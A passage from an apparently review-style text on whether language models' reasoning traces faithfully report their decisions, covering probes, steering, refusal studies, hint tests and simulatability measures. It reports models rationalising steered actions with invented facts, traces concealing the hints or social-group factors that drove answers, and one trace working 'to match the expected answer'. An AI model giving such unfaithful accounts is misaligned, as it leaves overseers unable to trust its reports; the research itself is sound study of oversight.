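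In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers on mathematics, logic and science questions. They defined the boundary differently, as the sentence that most raises the model's confidence in an answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the model also tested in the maze, the largest jump in confidence on one set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The same model's preference strengthened gradually in the maze, perhaps because a route through a maze, unlike a calculation, has no single line where the result appears. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through those of gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

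To check that the boundary meant something, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems and made the model answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived, changes before the boundary | Answer survived, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer, but this is too strong because heavy corruption of that text still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion. When the ending was corrupted, the model still had the intact working before it, whereas a corrupted beginning left it with no later text to help it recover. They also kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, so the positions don't cover questions that the model could answer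 from the start.

### Probes on hidden states

A forced answer interrupts the model with text it didn't write. A *linear probe* avoids this by reading the hidden state directly. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Researchers choose the weights w using runs whose outcome they know, then test the probe on other runs. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen run where the model acted above a randomly chosen run where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

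Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether an agent would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of the trace, the best probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.9 in the fourth. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

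A high score shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the action, but not that the model has already decided on it. Both collections include requests that none of the available tools can handle. A probe that detected this mismatch would predict the action well even if the model had not yet used the mismatch to choose an action.

Results on other tasks suggest that probe scores partly reflect how much reasoning a model still has to do. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* probed five instruction-tuned models just before their traces. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69–0.88 on logic puzzles, where a written trace generally helped most.

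Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the signal through whole traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, so the team trained a probe that learns which tokens to give more weight. They compared it with forced answers and with a second language model that read the trace and reported whether the trace had reached an answer. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could detect an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together in DeepSeek-R1. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker in gpt-oss-120b.

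Some of the apparent deliberation was real. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step when the probe had been confident throughout. In one trace, the model first favoured the answer for Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and its answer changed in the text and in the probe at about the same time. It is unclear which usually changes first. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow a shift in the probe, while gpt-oss-120b's changes of course tended to precede one, as we would expect if writing helps to drive the decision. But these patterns varied with the window that Boppana and colleagues used to match changes in the text to shifts in the probe.

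### Steering the decision

To test whether the early signal has any effect, researchers can change it. In *steering*, they average the hidden states from runs where the model acted and from runs where it didn't, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state of a new run:

v = μ(acted) − μ(did not act), h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the action and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering reversed 7–79% of tool decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The table gives the results at the strongest setting, and each figure is based on 100 requests.

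| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, with a trace | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, no trace | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, with a trace | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, no trace | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, with a trace | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, with a trace | 58% | 79% |

When steering flipped the model's decision, the trace often included a justification for the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote in its trace that the tool only adjusts the volume and that this must be what the user wanted, then set the volume to 100.

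Two other language models sorted the changes in the traces into six types. Where both agreed on the type and steering had induced a tool call, 156 of 161 traces contained either made-up facts supporting the call or a dismissal of a stated obstacle. When steering suppressed a call, only 4 of 88 did. Most of the others contained longer hesitation or switched back and forth between actions, and about a quarter gave a fluent argument for the new action. In one, the reasoning turned against searching because a request for a salon in Pleasanton hadn't named the state. "Rationalisation" therefore describes induced calls much better than suppressed ones.

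Steering changed the trace and the action together, so the rationalisation may have helped produce the action. Steering without a trace reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions in every comparison, which suggests the same thing, because the trace should have made no difference if the decision was already made. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so the difference could also arise because a long trace gave the vector more tokens to act on. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before the trace, even though the vector came from that state.

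*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* has the same limitation, since its steering continued through the answer. Some steered traces contained an invented premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In the second group, the steering can't have changed the answer through the stated reasons. Stopping the steering just before the answer, or giving the steered trace to an unsteered model, would help to separate the steering's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace.

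### Two studies of refusal

Refusing a harmful request is also an action, and two studies seem to disagree about whether the trace determines it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that it often does. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each trace, then scored how fully each response complied. Scores varied much less among responses from the same trace than across traces for the same prompt, so something in the trace's text must have affected the outcome.

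They then resampled from each point in the trace to find the decisive sentences. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the opening sentence often determined whether the model complied. For a prompt about identity theft, traces that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to almost full compliance in 15 runs, while those that began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to refusal every time. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually.

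The first opening presents the crime as the model's own puzzle, and the second presents it as a stranger's request. Neither is a statement about whether to refuse or comply. The result is therefore good evidence that small differences in wording can influence an action, but not that naming an action makes the model more likely to take it.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* is much more pessimistic about whether the trace affects the outcome. In four models, a linear probe on the first token's hidden state predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. After the first fifth of a trace, repeated continuations from the same prefix nearly always had the same outcome. Turning reasoning on did not change the usual outcome for 70–97% of prompts. These findings fit the earlier result that most swings between refusing and complying within a trace had no detectable effect.

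The two studies chose their prompts differently. For the sentence-level test, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 prompts per model from those whose responses differed sharply between traces but hardly varied within the same trace. Because this selects prompts where the trace decides the outcome, the test can show where in the trace that happens but not how often. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested wavering on 500 prompts drawn at random, half from a harmful pool and half from a benign one. Many of these prompts have an obvious answer. About three-quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of responses already went the same way, so those swings had little to change.

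Both sets of results can therefore be right. The early probe mostly has to tell prompts apart, which it can do from the request alone. It can't tell apart runs that begin with the same prompt and first token, and those are the runs in which the decisive openings matter. The studies agree that late text has little effect on the outcome. But an outcome that is fixed after a fifth of the trace may have been fixed by the text in that fifth, so this finding alone doesn't show that the trace is a rationalisation. The random sample gives the better estimate of how often reasoning changes a refusal. It suggests that this is rare, though for some models it affected up to 30% of prompts.

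### Harder tasks leave more for the trace to do

If the model can answer without its trace, an error in the trace should have little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by corrupting one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. The model's normal accuracy was highest on arithmetic, lower on MMLU and lowest on BIG-Bench Hard.

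The arithmetic errors were altered numbers and the others were altered statements, so Jia and Mu added the missing combinations:

| Kind of error | School arithmetic | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Altered statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty raised the figure for both kinds of error. The paper attributes 98.8% of the variation its statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the kind of error can still matter, since the table shows that it made a difference of 46 points on the hard arithmetic.

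One of their alterations confidently asserted a wrong answer, much like the verdicts inserted in the maze. The other four reversed a logical step, drew a false analogy, contradicted a premise or ruled out the right answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, each of the five carried through in 32–44% of cases. When the model could keep reasoning, naming an answer was evidently not much more effective than corrupting the argument. Later errors also had less effect, with 33.5% carrying through when inserted a quarter of the way into the trace and 22.5% when inserted three-quarters of the way in. Remarks about being tested similarly had the most effect at the start.

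Questions are "difficult" here if the model often gets them wrong, even if they need little working. Among MMLU subjects, errors in the trace carried through to the answer least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%), where the model has to recall a figure. The trace can affect the answer by holding intermediate results or by swaying a choice the model is unsure about. Many decisions by agents are probably of the second kind.

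The evidence is thinnest for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B carried errors through in 5.1% of cases on school arithmetic, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the pattern was weaker and didn't follow its accuracy. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the commitment boundary more than the task did. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an internal signal of the correct answer with its appearance in the text across nine models, and the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. A trace can therefore be useful even when it lags behind the model's internal state, and a task's difficulty is at best a rough guide to when the words in a trace matter.

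### How an early decision and a mention effect can coexist

A model that has decided early can still follow text that contradicts its decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the anachronism task was the one where wrong traces reversed most answers in every model, even though probes had predicted the answer almost perfectly before the trace. In the maze, too, the inserted remark often changed the forced answer when the model was nearly certain.

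An early decision is better thought of as a high probability than as a closed door. Suppose that an action statement always multiplies the odds of the named action by seven, as in the earlier invented example. Its effect in percentage points then depends on where the model started:

| Probability before the statement | Probability after it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | +22 points |
| 50% | 88% | +38 points |
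| 95% | 99% | +4 points |

Most statements that models write themselves belong in the bottom row, while the rival actions that experimenters insert belong in the top row. The same mechanism would therefore appear to have almost no effect in ordinary traces and a large effect in experiments.

To account for this, an experimenter can force the model to answer at each prefix, group prefixes by the probability it gives the action, and then randomly add the action statement, a neutral sentence or nothing within each group. If such statements only report decisions, naming the action should have no more effect than the neutral sentence in any group. If naming has an effect of its own, it should be easiest to see in the middle groups, where the model is undecided. The probability has to be measured before the statement is added, because the statement may change it, and grouping by a later measurement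 would hide the effect being tested.

Forced answers can be a poor measure of how settled a model's decision is, as they were when the reasoning mentioned a useful calculation that the model had not yet done. The experimenter should therefore also let the model finish its reasoning from a sample of the unaltered prefixes. If a forced answer gives deletion a probability of 95% but only 70% of full continuations end in deletion, the decision isn't settled, and the prefix belongs in a less confident group.

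## How researchers test whether a trace is an accurate account

An agent deletes the old backups, and the reason stated in its trace is that the disk is full. To find out whether that is true, a researcher needs evidence from outside the trace, which she usually gets by changing one thing in the prompt and seeing whether the action changes. If the agent deletes the backups just as often when the disk is half empty, the full disk made no difference. Once she knows what did make a difference, she can check whether it appears in the trace.

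### Planting a hint

A cause is easiest to establish when the researcher has planted it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach, the hint test, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues, such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the position of the answers, to prompts. The cues changed models' answers to hard reasoning puzzles without appearing in the explanations.

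Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on small models. Their counts for Google's gemma-3-4b-it show how it works:

1. They asked the model 2,376 school science questions and recorded its answers.
2. They asked each question again after a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", drawing the letter at random from the options the model had not chosen.
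3. They kept the 1,427 questions on which the model switched to the professor's answer.
4. A second language model read those 1,427 traces and judged whether each one clearly gave the professor's opinion as an influence. It found 246 that did and 1,181 that didn't.

The disclosure rate is 246 out of 1,427, or 17%. It excludes the other 949 questions because the model didn't adopt the professor's answer on them, so there was no such influence to report.

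Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types on 12 open-weight models and found higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a judge that used a broader definition of disclosure.

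Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the traces where it found none.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
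| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on him. A trace can include the professor's opinion and a plan to check it, followed by an argument that reaches the same answer. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), describes the keyword search as detecting mention and the Sonnet judge as assessing dependence. Only dependence bears on accuracy, because a trace that mentions a cue without giving it any role has not reported a cause. The choice of method also changes how models rank.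 Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by keyword search and panel, but seventh by the Sonnet judge.

Some traces are hard to classify by either standard. *CRoS* (2026) includes an example in which a question had a wrong answer planted in its metadata, and the model's response contained the line "Let's recalculate to match the expected answer." The line shows that the model was working towards a given answer, but not where that answer came from.

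Judges also make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces by hand, and their judge agreed with them on 80. The error rates they report imply that they found about 16 disclosures and the judge about 14, with only five in common. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them on 84. The overall disclosure rate may still be roughly right, but when the judge labels a particular trace as containing a disclosure, that label is poor evidence that it does.

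Another weakness is that some answers change by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, but included no neutral sentence for comparison, like the one in the maze. When the hint was a reminder of an earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) changed. Suppose a meaningless sentence would have moved 3% of answers to the same letter. Then more than a quarter of those 650 traces would have had no influence to report, and the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 49%, not 35.5%. The disclosure rate is therefore most likely to be understated for the hints that change the fewest answers.

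All Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which probably made the models more likely to disclose them. He cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that receives a correct hint can often write a sound argument for the answer without mentioning the hint.

The test produces data only when a model follows the hint, which makes it harder to run on newer models. Anthropic stated in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, that such tests no longer gave meaningful results on recent Claude models. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this, reporting that Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

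Young also compared traces with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may give no reasons at all. The list experiments by Hao and colleagues are better evidence of the gap because the researchers asked the models directly why they had left an item out.

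### When a trace leaves the cause out

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can omit a cause without being false. A transformer computes many things in parallel, so a short account has to leave some of them out. For example, a professor's opinion might make a model more favourable to option B, and the trace might correctly list the considerations that became prominent as a result without mentioning the opinion. They call such a trace incomplete and argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete traces as unfaithful.

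To support this, they took the traces that had failed the hint test and scored them by two other measures. In the filler test, they replaced the trace with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the trace, then asked the question again without any trace. They counted the trace as faithful if unlearning any of its steps changed the answer. These are some of the results for the professor hint:

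| Model and questions | Faithful by the filler test | Faithful by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it, school science | 45% (531 of 1,181) | 34% (239 of 711) |
| gemma-3-4b-it, multistep yes-or-no questions | 0% (0 of 83) | 0% (0 of 83) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, school science | 39% (61 of 158) | 65% (54 of 83) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multistep yes-or-no questions | 18% (12 of 68) | 84% (47 of 56) |

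In a later version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava added reasoning models and again found that the share exceeded 50% in some models.

The filler test measures influence, so it can't show that a trace is accurate. The server agent swayed by a dismissive remark would pass it, although its trace never mentioned the remark. The unlearning test comes closer to testing accuracy because it checks whether the model draws on the knowledge stated in the step. But a long trace has more chances to pass, and unlearning a step also changes some answers it shouldn't. For gemma-3-4b-it on the science questions, 7.5% of unrelated answers changed. If a typical trace had five steps, that rate alone would let about 32% of traces pass, close to the 34% in the table. The same calculation gives only about 11% for Llama-3.2-3B, so it doesn't explain that model's 65%.

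Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is a measure called faithful@k. They sample many traces for one question, keep the n whose answer switches to the hinted one, and count the c that disclose the hint. The measure is the probability that at least one of k traces drawn from the n discloses it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it averaged close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the answer, the average barely rose with k. The researchers argue that an increase indicates incompleteness, since the model discloses the hint when it has more room, and that little or no increase indicates real unfaithfulness.

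The arithmetic doesn't support that reading. Suppose that 15 of 100 traces disclose the hint. Then faithful@1 is 15% and faithful@16 is 94%, although the other 85 traces still don't disclose it. The measure has to rise with k whenever some traces disclose the hint and others don't. A high faithful@16 shows that the model can report the hint, but someone overseeing an agent usually has only one trace to read. Sixteen short traces also don't show what the model would write in one long trace.

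Silence about a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is invented. Zaman and Srivastava also found that traces that don't mention the hint still carry part of its effect when moved to prompts without it. They reasonably recommend treating the hint test as a measure of reporting. But lack of space is a weak excuse for omitting the hint, because a model could mention it in ten words. The omission is also rarely the trace's only flaw. When a hint moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one, a trace that argues for the wrong answer on other grounds must contain a mistake.

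Whether an incomplete trace counts as accurate depends partly on the standard. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, a trace that omits the hint is not accurate. That standard seems right for oversight, because the model would have answered differently without the hint.

### Comparing a factor's effect with its mentions

Hints are artificial, and real prompts already contain many things that might sway a model. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

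To turn this into a general test, they measured two quantities for every factor in a question. The first is its actual effect:

effect(F) = average over other values f′ of D_KL[ p(answer | F = f′) ‖ p(answer | F = f) ]

Here f is the factor's original value, and a second language model rewrites the question to change or remove it. The other quantity is the share of explanations that cite the factor as an influence. The accuracy score is the correlation between this share and the factor's effect, across all factors in the question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite factors in proportion to their effects, and a score below 0 means they tend to cite the factors that matter less.

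One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One man asks for help with the measurements and the other checks the oven. The model has to say which man is "generally incompetent", or that it can't tell.

| Factor | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
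| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Accuracy score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, the behaviour was just as ambiguous, but the model often picked the man who had asked for help. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups, and that its explanations hid this.

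GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 overstates the accuracy of its explanations. The model almost never cited wealth, which had three-quarters as much effect as the factor it always cited. A correlation over three factors can be high even if the explanations omit one of the two that matter, so the table of factors is more informative than the score.

Averaged over 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. On one question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any factor (0.32), but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

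This method needs no planted cue, but it examines only causes in the prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of naming an action in the trace. It also doesn't penalize a trace for leaving that effect out.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An accurate explanation should also help a reader predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. If a model's stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is mainly the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging explanations by whether they allow predictions about new inputs and whether those predictions are right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict once without the explanation and once with it, to isolate what the explanation contributes.

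Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from real datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other language models served as readers. Each saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

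gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the team reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. The average gain was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes, at 43%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with human readers as well as language models.

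Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations also led all five readers to the wrong prediction, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

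Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, these substitutes produced 88–95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a plausible account that any capable model could give, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people. Only the remaining difference, a small but consistent 2–4 points, suggests that models know their own reasons.

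### When the explanation gives the action away

Testing whether an explanation helps readers predict a model's action is misleading if the explanation names that action. "The moon is full, so I will delete the backups" makes the deletion easy to predict, even though the reason given is worthless. Researchers call this label leakage. Mayne and colleagues largely avoid it by showing all readers the model's original answer, with or without the explanation, and asking them to predict its answer in a different case.

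Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, worked on the problem before reasoning models existed. They trained language models to answer questions and explain their answers, and trained another model to play the reader. The reader predicts the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the reader is right from the explanation alone, they count the explanation as leaking. They then compute the reader's gain from adding the explanation to the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the plain average of the two:

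LAS = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Here is an invented example with 100 runs of the server agent, in which a reader predicts whether it deletes the backups:

| Traces | Runs | Right from the prompt alone | Right from prompt and trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60% | 90% | +30 points |

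The reader is right 90% of the time with the trace, but LAS is (40 − 10)/2, or 15 points, which is half the overall gain. The 10 is subtracted because the trace's reasons make the reader's predictions worse when the trace doesn't give the action away.

LAS only partly adjusts for leakage, because half of the score still comes from traces that name the action, and the 40-point gain there may be due entirely to the name. The figure for non-leaking traces better measures what the reasons contribute. But reasoning traces often end by stating the action, as most did in the maze, so the ones that don't may be unusual. A researcher could instead delete the action statements from every trace before showing it to the reader.

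Hase and colleagues found large gaps between raw accuracy and the adjusted score, LAS. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the reader predicted one model's answers 93.7% of the time with its explanations, but LAS was −15.8 points. Explanations written by people also leaked the answer, about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task. Their LAS was still positive, at 14.7 and 4.3 points respectively, so explanations that leak an answer can still contain useful reasons.

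They also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations. Of the three kinds of prediction, the reader's success at predicting from the explanation alone was most closely related to the ratings. LAS was hardly related to them. People seem to rate an explanation higher for naming the answer, which is a reason to distrust the impression that a clear, decisive trace explains what the agent did.

### Which steps look important and which are

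Readers also have to judge which parts of a long trace mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with measurements of each step's effect. They generated 50 continuations from each point in a trace and recorded how often the model reached its original final answer. They counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% confident that it changed this rate by more than ten percentage points.

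In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that both sound like routine checks. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, and the chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. In the second, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

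Du and colleagues had language models read and rate the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained some of these models on measured examples. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when consequential steps are ranked above the rest. Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so a random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, the researchers also estimated the best score a perfect judge could get.

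| | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained judges | 0.28–0.30 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Best attainable score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge scored a ninth of the attainable maximum. Training helped most on solutions with wrong answers. On correct solutions, only 8–16% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

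Some of the judges' errors may be disagreements about what importance means. Du and colleagues compare the rate just before and just after a step, which understates the role of steps that the model would nearly always write. Their example is one part of a logical expression, which the model has to work out but will work out in almost any continuation. A reader can correctly call that step important to the argument and still misjudge its measured score, because the score depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show.

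Steps that state the final answer often changed the outcome, and in incorrect solutions they did so more often than any other kind of step. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. We would expect this pattern if naming an answer can commit the model to it. But a step that states an answer may also contain the last piece of working, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning the answer.

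A planted cue made consequential steps much rarer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and asked for its verdict. Without a cue, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step. With a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Such a trace can pass the hint test by naming the cue, even if none of its sentences, including the one that names the cue, affected the answer.

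## Testing influence and accuracy on the same traces

Some researchers test the same traces for both influence and accuracy. Hao and colleagues did this by planting an instruction in the trace and later asking the model about the omission. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues in the prompt instead. They tested eight models on multiple-choice tasks, mostly common-sense questions, short mysteries and law-school entrance problems. They call these soft-reasoning tasks and chose most of them because earlier research had found that writing a trace barely improved accuracy on them.

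### Tracking confidence while a cue is in the prompt

To measure influence, they forced an answer after every step of the trace and recorded the model's confidence in the answer A that it eventually gave:

c_i = P(A | prompt, r₁, …, r_i)

Here r₁ to r_i are the steps so far, and c₀ is the confidence before any reasoning. If the line from c₀ to the end is flat, the steps did little to change the model's preference. If it rises, the text helped lead the model to its answer.

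The hint test measured accuracy, using either a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata as the cue. GPT-4.1 judged whether the trace gave the cue as a reason for the answer, and a bare mention didn't count.

The eight models included reasoning models, instruction-tuned models and distilled models. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests, and they reason step by step only when asked. Distilled models are smaller models that learned to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1.

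| Type of model | First answer revised after the trace | Professor disclosed | Answer key disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (3 models) | 25% | 1–11% | 0–1% |
| Reasoning (2 models) | 24% | 40–42% | 33–72% |
| Distilled (3 models) | 65% | 33–51% | 0–41% |

The revision rates are averages over all the tasks without cues. The disclosure rates come from two of the question sets and are corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

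The 65% partly reflects how badly distilled models answer without a trace. On common-sense questions with five options, all three were right only 19–20% of the time without one, which is no better than guessing, and 66–86% of the time with one. A model that starts with a guess will revise most of its answers. The two reasoning models were already right 84–85% of the time without a trace, so they had little to correct. But on the law-school logic puzzles, a trace raised one reasoning model's accuracy from 32% to 89% and the other's from 40% to 93%, so their low average doesn't mean that they never need a trace.

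On the cued questions, influence and accuracy each occurred without the other. In two distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, confidence in the suggested answer often climbed during the trace, in much the same way whether or not the trace acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested answer was generally high from the start and stayed there, even in traces that credited the cue.

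In the distilled models, confidence often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. The model may instead be repeating the answer, since the last step often states it and the model has to answer straight afterwards. The wrong last lines in Garcia's arithmetic problems had a large effect of this kind. Cutting the trace just before the sentence that names the answer would show how much of the jump remains.

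The cue also stayed in the prompt throughout, so a rise in confidence could come from the trace alone or from the trace together with the cue.

### Moving a silent trace to a prompt without the hint

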